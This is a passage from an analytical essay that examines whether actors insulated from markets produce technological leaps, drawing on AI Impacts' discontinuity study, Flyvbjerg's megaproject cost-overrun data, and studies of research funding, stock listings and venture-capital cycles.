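Applying the same test to the whole list, with an exponential curve through the records AI Impacts used, shrinks the Paris Gun's jump to about 60 years, YBCO's to 33, the missile's to 28 and the second cable's to 12. Only Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first cable, nuclear weapons and, barely, the Atlantic flight would remain above a century. Insulated actors would then have made one of five jumps on the strict reading and three of five on the loose one. AI Impacts had reasons for choosing straight lines in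 these cases, but the count is weak evidence because it depends so much on that choice.

### Why the count proves little

Even a reliable list would lack a base rate, the share of all records, including ordinary ones, that insulated actors set. If states set nine-tenths of the records in some group of trends, they should make about nine-tenths of the jumps by chance alone.

States dominate several of the trends that AI Impacts chose. Only governments send military payloads across oceans. Every altitude jump after 1914 up to the V-2 came from guns and rockets built for armed forces. Physicists who search for superconductors rarely have customers, and for most of history rulers and churches built the very tall structures. It is therefore unsurprising to find an insulated actor behind a jump in any of these fields.

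If insulated actors set exactly half of the records across all 38 trends, ten records picked at random would include seven or more of theirs 17 per cent of the time, so even the loose count could easily be luck. The ten jumps are also not independent, because four concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the two cables were successive attempts at the same thing. If the 1858 cable had failed a few weeks sooner, before carrying any messages, the list would have one fewer private venture.

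Transatlantic passenger travel allows a rough version of the right comparison. Between 1841 and 1909, competing liners set dozens of speed records, and the largest jump among them equalled ten years of progress. The aeroplane that followed, which had wartime origins, made a jump of 351 years. Actors disciplined by the market set most of the records on this trend but made none of its large robust jumps. However, the aeroplane differed from the liners in both technology and funding, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

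The requirement that a jump be robust may also have excluded some commercial cases. Nineteen other events represented more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts considered the earlier trends too sparse or erratic to trust. These events include the Eiffel Tower, which Gustave Eiffel built mostly with private money in exchange for the income from visitors, and two early New York skyscrapers, built by a sewing-machine company and an insurance company. Churches and monarchs paid for some of the other excluded cases, so it is hard to say whether commercial cases would make up a larger or smaller share of a complete list.

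Sempere's 12 big discontinuities include nuclear weapons, rockets, spaceflight and radar, which developed mainly in state programmes. Sempere himself credits radar's rapid progress to massive state funding. But the 12 also include printing, petroleum, aluminium production, cars and PCR (a method of copying DNA), which developed mainly as businesses. This sorting is crude, because a whole technology has many funders, but it suggests that the prominence of states and eccentrics on AI Impacts' list partly reflects the choice of trends.

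### Features jump more than the things people pay for

The most relevant pattern in the study concerns what people measured. AI Impacts separates features, which are good to have but far from the whole purpose of the work, from measures of performance or value. A ship's size is a feature. The amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day measures performance, because it is close to the purpose of having a gin. The price of books is a rough measure of value.

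| | Features of products (16 trends) | All other measures (22 trends) |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps of ten years or more, per trend | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| Jumps of a century or more, per trend | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Share of trends with any jump | 81% | 32% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because ships and tall structures supply most of the jumps in the first column and some of them appear several times under slightly different definitions. The gap in that row is smaller but still large. None of the three measures of value jumped, although value was so hard to measure that the researchers could have missed a jump.

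The need to win customers may explain this. Customers care about the whole product, so a firm that makes one feature extreme at the expense of the rest will usually lose sales. An actor who doesn't need customers can give up almost everything for one feature, as the makers of the Paris Gun gave up accuracy, payload and barrel life for range. But a firm can do the same by mistake, as the one behind the *Great Eastern* did. Features are also easier to measure than value, so people may just be better at noticing jumps in features.

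If attention from paying customers smooths progress, trends should become less jumpy as more people work directly on improving them. Grace lists whether this happens as an open question. The study's closest thing to evidence comes from ocean liners. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* points out that progress was gradual when shipping lines competed openly for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest crossing. The record moved in bigger steps in the later era of flight, when record crossings seem to have been less of a goal. The researchers call this weak support for the idea that neglected measures jump more, which seems right for a single trend.

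### What came after each jump

Three of the ten jumps led to records that stood for decades or longer. After Djoser, Egyptian kings built four successively taller pyramids in about a century, ending at 146.5 metres, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. Nobody built another ship as large as the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. The Paris Gun's altitude record lasted until 1942, when the V-2, a rocket, passed it. In each case, somebody had wanted one feature far more than anyone did soon afterwards.

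The second cable, by contrast, established a business. Faster cables followed about thirty and sixty years later, and total transatlantic cable capacity grew smoothly from 1956 to 2018, the period for which AI Impacts has figures. The Golden Gate Bridge, with a span of 4,200 feet, broke the George Washington Bridge's record within six years. Nuclear weapons and missiles also kept improving, and military rivals paid for the work.

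Progress after the Atlantic flight was slower. The next jump on that trend came in 1938, when an airliner made the crossing at 174 knots. Shipping companies began to abandon their Atlantic passenger services only in the 1950s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. By then, aeroplanes had been able to cross faster than the liners for more than thirty years, but developing one that could replace the liners had taken most of that time.

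Grace noticed that a jump often marks the start of a faster trend. Fifteen of the study's 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

YBCO shows both patterns. The record superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBCO and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards, passing 130 kelvin by 1993. The record at ordinary pressure then stood for more than 30 years. Researchers at the University of Houston and Argonne National Laboratory have now raised it by about 17 kelvin by squeezing a related ceramic in a diamond press and releasing the pressure very quickly. Argonne's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* lists the funders, including the US Air Force, the Department of Energy, the State of Texas and two private endowments.

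## What the record of cost overruns shows

The *Great Eastern* cost more than twice its original estimate, and the atomic bomb cost about fifteen times an early one. If ordinary large projects also overspend, overruns like these are poor evidence that a project made a technological leap, or that its builders were insulated from customers and investors who might have stopped the spending.

### How often large projects overrun

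Most of the evidence comes from the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues, who have spent more than twenty years comparing the estimated and actual costs of large projects. They measure a *cost overrun*, adjusted for inflation, against the estimate the owner had when deciding to build. A project that costs 1.4 times its estimate has an overrun of 40 per cent.

*What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports that nine in ten megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more, go over budget. The figure comes from a sample of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries, analysed in *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2004). Those projects cost about $90 billion in total, or $350 million on average, so many of them were not megaprojects by that definition.

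Flyvbjerg and Bester's *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) used a larger sample of 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. The average overrun ranged from 24 per cent for roads to 85 per cent for dams. Flyvbjerg and Bester included every project they could find reliable documents for, so the sample is not random. They think the true figures are worse, because badly run projects often don't release their accounts. But some of their data came from auditors and earlier studies, which may concentrate on projects that went wrong.

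Flyvbjerg's 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, *How Big Things Get Done*, draws on more than 16,000 projects. According to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the book in strategy+business, 91.5 per cent of them went over budget, finished late or both, and the mean overrun was 62 per cent. The share is much lower when only cost overruns are counted. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compared costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types and found that 5,596, or 51 per cent, went over budget.

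The share varies widely by type. In the table, the averages and the last column come from that 2026 paper. The shares over budget come from slightly older figures in Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2024), *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Share over budget | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 39% | 2% |
| Roads | 15% | 58% | 10% |
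| Rail | 39% | 71% | 27% |
| Defence | 52% | 51% | 20% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 91% | 42% |
| IT | 73% | 41% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 97% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 100% | 76% |

"Nine in ten" fits aerospace and nuclear power but is too high for roads and much too high for IT. Overruns also vary by location. *Different Cost Performance* (2013) found that Dutch transport projects overran considerably less often than projects worldwide, and that rail, the worst transport type elsewhere, had the smallest average overrun in the Netherlands. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a review, cites an earlier study with an average overrun of only about 7.9 per cent.

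Flyvbjerg also estimates that one megaproject in a thousand meets its targets for cost, time and benefits. He multiplies together a one-in-ten chance of meeting each target, which assumes that the three outcomes are independent, but late projects tend to overspend. If 91.5 per cent of projects missed their budget, their schedule or both, then 8.5 per cent met both, whereas his method would give 1 per cent.

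### The fat tail

Most IT projects finish within budget, yet their average overrun is 73 per cent because extreme cases are common enough to dominate the average, a pattern called a *fat tail*. According to strategy+business, 18 per cent of IT projects overran by more than half, and their average overrun was 447 per cent, which is enough to account for the whole 73 per cent. The worst case in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) was a project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

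Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the tail with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a project costs more than x times its estimate is proportional to:

1 / x^α

The smaller α is, the fatter the tail. α was 2.63 for solar power, wind power, pipelines and electricity transmission combined, and 0.97 for all other types. In the first group's tail, about one in six projects that reach a given multiple of their estimate also reach twice that multiple. In the second group's tail, about half do. A Pareto distribution with α of 1 or less has no finite average, so the average of past overruns in the second group would be a poor guide to the next one. That conclusion is uncertain because 0.97 is very close to 1 and real projects stop when nobody will pay any more.

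### Why the estimates are too low

Flyvbjerg (2007), in *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects*, favors optimism and deliberate understatement as explanations for cost overruns. He rejects the explanation that planners simply make mistakes because forecasting is hard, since honest mistakes should make estimates too high about as often as too low.

As an example of optimism, Flyvbjerg and Bester recall the head of a large infrastructure company who blamed a high-speed railway's overrun on delays, unexpected geology and rising prices. They replied that all three are normal on such projects. The company had assumed that it could build several years faster than usual, had not investigated the ground enough, and had expected stable prices even though they have historically varied widely.

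The evidence for deliberate understatement of costs comes mainly from interviews. A British planner told researchers that "you will often as a planner know the real costs", but that politicians did not want to hear them because a high figure made national funding less likely. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in a newspaper column that the first budget for a civic project is "really just a down payment". These statements show that some people understate costs on purpose, but not how many. The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui dispute that deception is widespread and attribute overruns more to changes in a project's scope after the decision to build. Flyvbjerg and Bester would reply that planners know scopes change and still fail to allow for it.

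Flyvbjerg also describes what attracts people to huge projects. Politicians get a monument, contractors and unions get money and jobs, and designers get something beautiful. Engineers get the excitement of building the longest, the fastest or the first of something, which he calls the "technological sublime". This last attraction is the most relevant to leaps, because an engineer who badly wants to build the biggest ship in the world has a reason both to attempt a leap and to believe, or offer, a low cost estimate. Leaps and overruns could then occur together regardless of who owns the project.

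Finally, funders choose between projects partly on their estimates. Other things being equal, the projects that look best on paper are those with the largest errors in their favour, which Flyvbjerg calls "survival of the unfittest". The same selection could have produced a project like the *Great Eastern* even if builders' estimates were accurate on average. It also weakens his argument that honest mistakes don't explain the overruns. Flyvbjerg and Bester concede that even balanced estimates would lead to overruns if owners built only what looked favourable, so the lopsided record does not by itself prove optimism or lying.

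### How weak a clue an overrun is

How far an overrun should raise our estimate of the odds that a project is a leap depends on how common overruns are in both groups:

odds after seeing the overrun = odds before × (share of leaps that overrun / share of other projects that overrun)

The fraction in brackets is called the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 10,000 large projects are leaps, and that 9,000 of the projects overran, including all ten leaps. A project picked at random has a one in 1,000 chance of being a leap. If we learn that it overran, the chance rises to ten in 9,000, or one in 900. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

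The newer data make an overrun somewhat more informative. If only 51 per cent of projects overrun, the ratio is about 2, and the chance rises to one in 508. The ratio is back to 1.1 for aerospace, which is probably a fairer comparison for Concorde or a missile, and it is 1.03 for nuclear power.

Even a very large overrun is a weak clue that a project is a leap. About 18 per cent of the 11,011 projects went more than 50 per cent over budget, so if every leap did too, the ratio would be 5.5, and 180 of every 181 projects with such an overrun would still not be leaps. In aerospace, where 42 per cent of projects go that far over, the ratio would be only 2.4. Some leaps probably overran by less. The contract for the second Atlantic cable, for instance, set most of the manufacturer's payments in advance.

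Most projects that overrun their budgets produce no new technology. Flyvbjerg lists overruns of 1,600 per cent for the Scottish Parliament building, 590 per cent for a Canadian firearms register and 440 per cent for the Bank of Norway's headquarters. We remember Concorde's overrun because the aircraft was extraordinary. Concorde is on the same list at 1,100 per cent, although the overrun on its development alone was probably a little under 300 per cent in real terms.

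### Does private money behave differently?

Private investors paid for the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France. When its owner, Eurotunnel, first sold shares to the public, it told investors that 10 per cent "would be a reasonable allowance" for unforeseen construction costs. Flyvbjerg reports that construction cost 80 per cent more than budgeted and financing 140 per cent more, while revenue was half the forecast. According to a later economic evaluation, the tunnel's rate of return was minus 14.5 per cent, and the British economy would have been better off without it. Eurotunnel became insolvent, and many of its investors lost their money.

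The tunnel works well. Passengers get a fast, convenient service for less than it cost to provide, and the investors covered the difference. Like the shareholders of the *Great Eastern*, the investors were mistaken. They were fully exposed to the market, but they learned of their mistake only after they had paid for the tunnel.

One failure could be bad luck, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared overruns by type of owner. They could do this for 15 bridges and tunnels.

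| Owner | Projects | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | 4 | 34% |
| State-owned enterprise | 3 | 110% |
| Other public body, usually a ministry | 8 | 23% |

Private owners had slightly larger cost overruns than ministries, though with so few projects the difference could easily be chance. The Channel Tunnel is presumably one of the four private projects. If so, the other three overran by about 19 per cent on average, and without the tunnel private owners would have done better than ministries.

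State-owned enterprises had the worst cost overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that these companies escape both the public scrutiny that a ministry faces and the competition that a private firm faces. If so, accountability matters more than ownership. But this explanation is based on only three projects, and the evidence from railways is mixed. On high-speed lines, state-owned enterprises overran by 88 per cent and other public bodies by 15 per cent, but three Japanese projects account for much of the gap. On urban lines, state-owned enterprises had smaller overruns than other public bodies.

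Private finance brings one useful check. Flyvbjerg notes that banks usually hire their own advisers to make a separate forecast instead of trusting the promoter's. He adds that private capital does not solve the problem and sometimes makes it worse.

The market and the state differ more clearly in what happens after an overrun. Kmart, an American retailer, went bankrupt after a billion-dollar IT project failed, and senior managers at Airbus lost their jobs over delays and overruns on the A380 airliner. By contrast, a city that hosts the Olympic Games must promise in advance to cover any overspending, which makes a soft budget constraint part of the contract. Budzier and Flyvbjerg compare this to writing a blank cheque. The Games have a fixed opening date and their hosts can't easily cut the programme, so they can only respond to problems by spending more. All 23 Games with usable data went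 over budget.

A guaranteed budget is not enough to produce technological leaps. The Olympics have had one, and it has mostly produced stadiums rather than new technology. The bomb project's budget also grew whenever necessary, but its goal was to reach a physical threshold, and overspending helped it get there faster.

### Overruns in AI data centres

Private companies are now investing very large sums in AI data centres. *Oracle's New Mexico data center reportedly hits cost overruns* (Hess, 2026) reports that a $165 billion project is costing more than expected because of local concern about its energy needs. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) describes delays caused by slow permits and shortages of equipment and labour.

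At least 47 large US data-centre projects had been delayed, withdrawn or failed to win approval by mid-October 2026, according to a regulatory-information firm's count reported by the Financial Times and then by 정 (2026) in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. The count does not include the number of projects that went ahead on time, so it does not show what share ran into trouble. A delay is also not the same as a cost overrun, although Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that each extra year between decision and opening was associated with about 4.6 percentage points more overrun on transport projects.

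None of the 23 project types in Flyvbjerg's 2026 data is a data centre, so nobody can yet say whether data centres overrun more than roads or nuclear plants. A data centre contains thousands of nearly identical machines, and repetition usually makes costs easier to predict, but the reported problems come mostly from things that differ from site to site, such as grid connections and permits.

Investors are already reacting. 정 reports that shares in CoreWeave, which runs AI data centres, fell by 23.6 per cent in a week, and that some companies in the business have postponed plans to sell shares. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, may be able to cancel a $45 billion contract with the British firm Nscale if Nscale cannot finance a site in West Virginia or deliver it on time. Here commercial discipline is taking effect before construction is finished, which the Channel Tunnel's investors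 did not achieve. It affects the firms that own the data centres first, and the AI developers who rent the machines may lose capacity without bearing most of the financial loss.

### The Hiding Hand

In 1967, after studying eleven development projects, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that underestimating a project's cost might be useful if it gets good projects started. He thought that planners underestimate both the difficulties and their own ability to solve them. They would never begin if they knew the difficulties, but once they have begun they have to be inventive, and the project turns out as well as they had hoped or better. Hirschman called this the *Hiding Hand*, because something seems to hide the difficulties from planners for their own good.

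If he was right, commercial discipline would lead investors with accurate forecasts to reject projects that would have succeeded, and the people who went ahead would be mistaken about the cost or indifferent to it. That would support a causal link between insulation and leaps.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested the idea on the 2,062 public investments in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015). They reasoned that if Hirschman was right, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. They measured benefits by use in the first year, such as traffic on a road or power from a dam. Only 327 projects had figures for both costs and benefits. For these, costs averaged 1.53 times the estimate and benefits 0.89 times, and in 78 per cent of cases the benefits did not make up for the cost. Flyvbjerg and Bester give that last figure as 80 per cent.

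Some projects did behave as Hirschman described. A light railway near Karlsruhe in Germany cost 78 per cent more than planned, but its use exceeded the forecast by 158 per cent. However, one of Hirschman's own favourite success stories, a paper mill in Pakistan, turned into a disaster soon after he finished his study.

Lavagnon Ika, who studies project management, answered with a survey in which World Bank supervisors rated 161 projects from memory on a seven-point scale. He found the double failure of high costs and low benefits in only 3 per cent of them, and the Hiding Hand about four times as often. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) objects that supervisors tend to remember their own projects favourably, and that Ika counted scores of one to three as failure and four to seven as success, so random answers would have produced a majority of successes. Both objections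 are strong, but Flyvbjerg is less careful when he applies his own 80 per cent figure to all 2,062 projects, since the comparison was possible for only 327.

Ika and another critic, Graham Room, also argued that first-year use leaves out a project's wider effects on the economy. Flyvbjerg cites a review by the transport economist Roger Vickerman, who found that such effects, where they exist, typically add 10 to 20 per cent to the benefits. Adding 20 per cent to the average of 0.89 gives 1.07, still far below 1.53.

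Another problem with the test is that a project can fall short of its forecast and still be worth building. If planners expected benefits worth three times the cost and made exactly the average errors, the actual benefits would be about 1.7 times the cost. Society would gain from the project, and an honest estimate would have shown that, yet the test counts it against Hirschman. The test refutes his claim that happy surprises are typical, but it does not show that four-fifths of the projects were mistakes.

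### From roads and dams to inventions

The wider database does include some inventive work, such as aerospace and defence projects, and cost overruns there are worse than for roads. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope went 450 per cent over budget. People building something for the first time will probably underestimate its cost, whoever owns the project.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues would explain this by repetition. They call solar power, wind power, pipelines and electricity transmission "modular natives" because builders assemble them from many copies of the same unit, and they report an average overrun of 12 per cent for these against 54 per cent for everything else. The test is partly circular, since the four types they chose as modular are exactly the four with the smallest average overruns. But the pattern is plausible, and it fits the history of solar panels, whose price fell by about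 90 per cent in a decade as manufacturers made more of them, without a single spectacular project. The builders of a technological leap usually have no earlier copies to learn from.

In Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, costs have a much fatter tail than benefits. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, was 724 for costs and 6.5 for benefits, compared with 3 for a bell curve. A railway can cost ten times its estimate, but it can't carry a thousand times its expected passengers. An invention's benefits have no such limit, because other people can copy it and use it for things its maker never considered.

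Flyvbjerg and Bester asked whether a few great successes might pay for the many disappointments, as they can for investors in start-ups. They found the opposite for public investments. This is unsurprising, since the width of a road or the flow of a river limits the benefits, and the result can't be carried over to research.

The comparison is awkward for something as original as the Sydney Opera House, which cost 1,400 per cent more than planned but which few Australians now regret. Flyvbjerg argues that the real loss was the buildings its architect, Jørn Utzon, might have designed later if his career had recovered from the dispute over the overrun. A forecast of first-year use would include neither those buildings nor the Opera House's fame.

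The data also omit programmes that ended without a result, such as Germany's wartime search for nuclear energy, because an overrun is the difference between a finished project's cost and its estimate. A fair test of whether Hirschman's idea applies to inventions would have to include the cost of failed research as well as the eventual value of successful research.

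## What studies of research funding and ownership show

Unlike Flyvbjerg's data, studies of scientists and young companies can count failed attempts as well as successes, and can compare people doing similar work with different amounts of protection. This makes them a better test than the history of any single ship or bomb of whether insulation causes original work.

### Two ways to pay a biologist

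In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into that project anyway, knowing that his funding would end if he did not get results in time. Within four years he had strong evidence that the method worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it.

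Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, suspect that few scientists would take that gamble. They compared NIH grants with appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit research organisation. A typical NIH grant lasted three years and paid for a specified project. Reviewers often wanted evidence beforehand that the project would succeed. HHMI usually appointed a scientist for five years, allowed changes of direction, arranged detailed feedback from eminent researchers, and kept paying for two years if it did not renew the appointment. The first review was lenient, and how much a scientist had published did not predict renewal until the second.

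The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, who still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues dropped 49 people who had no good match, gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists, and measured how much each group's output changed.

HHMI appointment raised the number of papers scientists published by 39 per cent, the number in the most-cited 5 per cent of the field by 55 per cent, and the number in the most-cited 1 per cent by 97 per cent. HHMI scientists and the comparison group began to diverge only after four or five years. HHMI scientists also published about 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower for citations than anything they had written before their appointment. This is evidence that selection alone does not explain the gains,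 because a committee that had merely picked better scientists should have ended up with fewer flops.

The main weakness is that HHMI did not choose its scientists at random. Before appointment, they already averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1 per cent, against 3.7 for the prize winners. Statistical weighting can correct for a difference in publication records, but not for a judge's hunch that someone is about to try something bold. HHMI scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than the prize winners.

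A more basic problem is that neither group of researchers had customers. The study suggests that tolerance of failure helps, but it can't show that insulation from the market does, because both groups were insulated.

### Why it can pay to forgive early failure

The theory behind the comparison comes from *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011), which shows that the best contract for encouraging someone to try a new approach tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for later success. The example below is a simplified version with invented numbers.

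Suppose a researcher works in two stages. A familiar method produces a result half the time, and each result is worth 100 to the funder. A new method has a 20 per cent chance of being sound. If sound, it produces a result worth 300 in each stage. If not, it produces nothing in the first stage, and the researcher switches to the familiar method for the second. The funder can count results immediately but can't yet tell how valuable each one is, so it pays 10 for every result.

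| | Familiar method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a result in stage one | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of a result in stage two | 50% | 60% |
| Expected value to the funder | 100 | 160 |
| Expected pay, if both stages count | 10 | 8 |
| Expected pay, if both count and an early failure means dismissal | 7.5 | 4 |
| Expected pay, if only stage two counts | 5 | 6 |

The 60 per cent is the 20 per cent chance that the new method works plus half of the remaining 80 per cent. The funder would gain from the new method, but a researcher whose pay depends on both stages does better with the familiar one, and the threat of dismissal increases that advantage. Paying only for the second stage makes the new method the better choice for both. A fixed salary would favour neither method and would give the researcher no reason to work hard at either.

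Manso's theory also requires that the researcher get timely feedback, because much of the benefit comes from abandoning a bad method quickly. And it requires the funder to commit in advance to keeping the researcher on after a failure, because dismissal may seem sensible at the time.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the idea on people running a simulated lemonade stand. One group earned a fixed wage, another a share of all profits, and a third a share of profits from the second half only. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 80 per cent of the third group finished with the best location for their stand, against 60 per cent of those on a fixed wage and 40 per cent of those sharing all profits. The threat of dismissal could also discourage exploration. Running a simulated lemonade stand is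 very different from laboratory research, but the experimenters decided who got which contract, so the selection problem in the HHMI study does not arise.

### When a company sells shares to the public

A company that lists on a stock exchange gets money and many new owners who can sell at any moment. Comparing the same company before and after listing is misleading, because companies often list just after a breakthrough and might have become less inventive anyway. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, therefore compared companies that listed with companies that applied to list and then withdrew. The sample in a draft of the paper (Bernstein 2011) included 1,488 companies that listed and 323 that withdrew, from 1985 to 2003.

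Weaker companies may be more likely to withdraw their applications to list, so Bernstein used chance movements in share prices after companies applied. Many applicants withdraw if prices fall. In the two months after application, the NASDAQ, an American share index, fell by an average of 6 per cent for companies that withdrew and rose by 3 per cent for those that listed. Companies that applied just before a fall otherwise resembled the rest of that year's applicants.

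Suppose a third of applicants go public whatever the market does, a third always withdraw, and a third go public only if the market rises. If applicants that faced a rising market later have 10 per cent fewer citations per patent than the rest, the whole difference must come from the third whose decision depended on the market. Going public therefore reduced that group's citations per patent by about 30 per cent.

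On the real data, listing reduced citations per patent by 40 per cent over the next five years (the draft had estimated 50 per cent) and left the number of patents unchanged. Important inventors tended to leave, and the patents of those who stayed attracted fewer citations. *Want your company to remain innovative?*, a 2015 report on phys.org, describes a study that counted innovations instead of patents. It similarly found that companies introduced more innovations after listing, but less groundbreaking ones.

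In Bernstein's draft, the fall was smaller at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. This fits the idea that managers avoid uncertain projects when they fear for their jobs, but Bernstein could not rule out that the fall happened because inventors had less to gain once other people owned most of the company.

The estimate applies only to companies whose decision to list could be changed by a market swing, and 95 of the 323 withdrawals came in 2000, as the internet boom was ending. The companies that stayed private were not strongly insulated from the market, since they still had to find customers and about half had venture capital backing. Newly listed companies also bought technology from others. Bought patents made up almost a third of their patent holdings and were better than those they produced themselves, so some of the original work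 may have moved to smaller firms instead of disappearing.

In industries that depend heavily on outside finance, however, listed companies have had more patents, and more novel ones, than similar private companies. European companies that listed became more profitable and expanded into more countries, which suggests that they were concentrating on selling their existing products. Being listed seems to make some companies more cautious, but a company that can't pay for its research without the stock market may still be better off listed.

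### Shareholders who can tell bad luck from bad management

Some shareholders may even protect managers who take risks. In *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013) studied 803 listed American companies between 1991 and 1999. They compared the share of each company owned by institutions such as pension funds with its number of patents, weighted by citations. An extra ten percentage points of institutional ownership went with about 7 per cent more of these weighted patents, or 188 rather than 176 for the average company.

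Aghion and colleagues found that each additional percentage point of institutional ownership was associated with about 0.9 per cent more weighted patents in competitive industries, with no clear increase elsewhere. This is the reverse of what we would expect if institutions increased innovation by making lazy managers work harder. In that case, they should matter most where competition is weak, because strong competition already keeps managers busy.

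Their preferred explanation is that a large, well-informed owner can tell whether a project failed through bad luck or bad management, which makes it safer for managers to try projects that might fail. Among about 250 companies with records of dismissals, a drop in profits was less likely to lead to the chief executive's dismissal where institutions owned more of the company. Ownership by funds that roughly track a share index, and so have little reason to study any one company, showed no link with innovation.

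Institutions may also buy shares in companies they already expect to innovate. To deal with this, the study used membership of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which was associated with about nine percentage points more institutional ownership. The correction is not very convincing. One version gave an effect ten times the ordinary estimate, which Aghion and colleagues attribute to measurement error or to institutions buying underperformers. The larger estimate could equally mean that membership affects companies in other ways. Joining an index also attracts funds that track it, the type of investor that seemed to have no effect.

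### More failures and bigger successes

Investors in start-ups usually provide money for a limited period, after which the company has to raise more. A promising company can fail because nobody happens to be investing when its money runs out. This is less likely during a boom, so founders and their first investors face less pressure from the need to raise another round.

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2004, and compared those first funded in busy quarters with those first funded in quiet ones. The last three rows of the table below cover only companies that eventually went public.

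| | Funded in busy quarters | Funded in quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Listed on a stock exchange | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the first three years | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Start-ups funded in busy quarters failed more often than those funded in quiet quarters, but were worth more when they succeeded. Carelessness among investors would not alone explain this, because it would have led them to fund worse companies, which would fail more often and also be worth less when they succeeded. Multiplying the share of start-ups that went public by the average value of those that did gives about $38 million per start-up funded in a busy quarter and $26 million per start-up funded in a quiet one. This calculation leaves out companies that other firms bought and does not adjust for the larger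 sums that investors had put in during booms.

The internet bubble accounts for some of the difference in failures. With 1998 to 2000 excluded, the effect of a busy market on failure falls by more than half, though the effect on value at listing hardly changes.

Booms may also occur because risky new technologies have appeared, and the technology may then cause both the increase in funding and the results. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tried to separate the effect of money from that of technology by looking at how much had gone into buyout funds one to two years earlier. These funds buy established companies, but pension funds and universities tend to increase their investments in buyouts and start-ups together. Money that reached start-ups for this reason had the same effects, and they were stronger. The method is valid only if general optimism did not drive both the buyouts and the riskier start-ups,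 which is hard to verify.

The same investors made riskier choices in busy periods, and the larger successes came mainly to the experienced ones. In a separate theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf propose that extremely novel technologies may need a hot market to survive their early years. Everyone in such a market wants a profit, and many lose their own money, so it does not provide insulation the way a state or a patron does. If more original companies do emerge from booms, people can get much of the benefit of insulation without leaving the market.

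### Soft budgets that produced little

In *Innovation and Dynamism*, the Hungarian economist János Kornai credits capitalism with every revolutionary new product for civilian use, and socialism with new military products at most. Yet socialist governments routinely rescued enterprises that overspent, a practice Kornai described with the term he introduced, "soft budget constraint". His account suggests that covering losses is not enough to encourage invention.

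"Every" is a little too strong, because Otto Wichterle invented the soft contact lens in socialist Czechoslovakia in 1961, although an American company, Bausch & Lomb, mass-marketed it. What counts as revolutionary is also a matter of judgement, but the record is so lopsided that a few disputed entries would hardly change it. It is the best evidence against the claim that insulation in general produces leaps.

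Part of the explanation is that socialist managers could still be punished, even though they were insulated from bankruptcy. Their rewards depended on meeting production targets. A manager who stopped a production line to try a new process could miss this year's target, and would gain little if the process worked, since planners set the prices and might raise the target. In terms of Manso's theory, such managers were penalized for early failure and got almost nothing for late success. Socialist states also restricted the exchange of technical information, so soft budgets can't be the whole explanation.

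The economists Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu proposed another mechanism in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (1998). A funder with a hard budget can start many uncertain projects and stop the bad ones, but a funder with a soft budget struggles to stop any, because once it has spent part of the money, finishing a project looks better than writing it off. Managers know this, so they have no reason to admit early that a project is failing. The funder can protect itself only by screening every proposal heavily before it starts, which causes delay and tends to eliminate ideas that nobody can yet evaluate.

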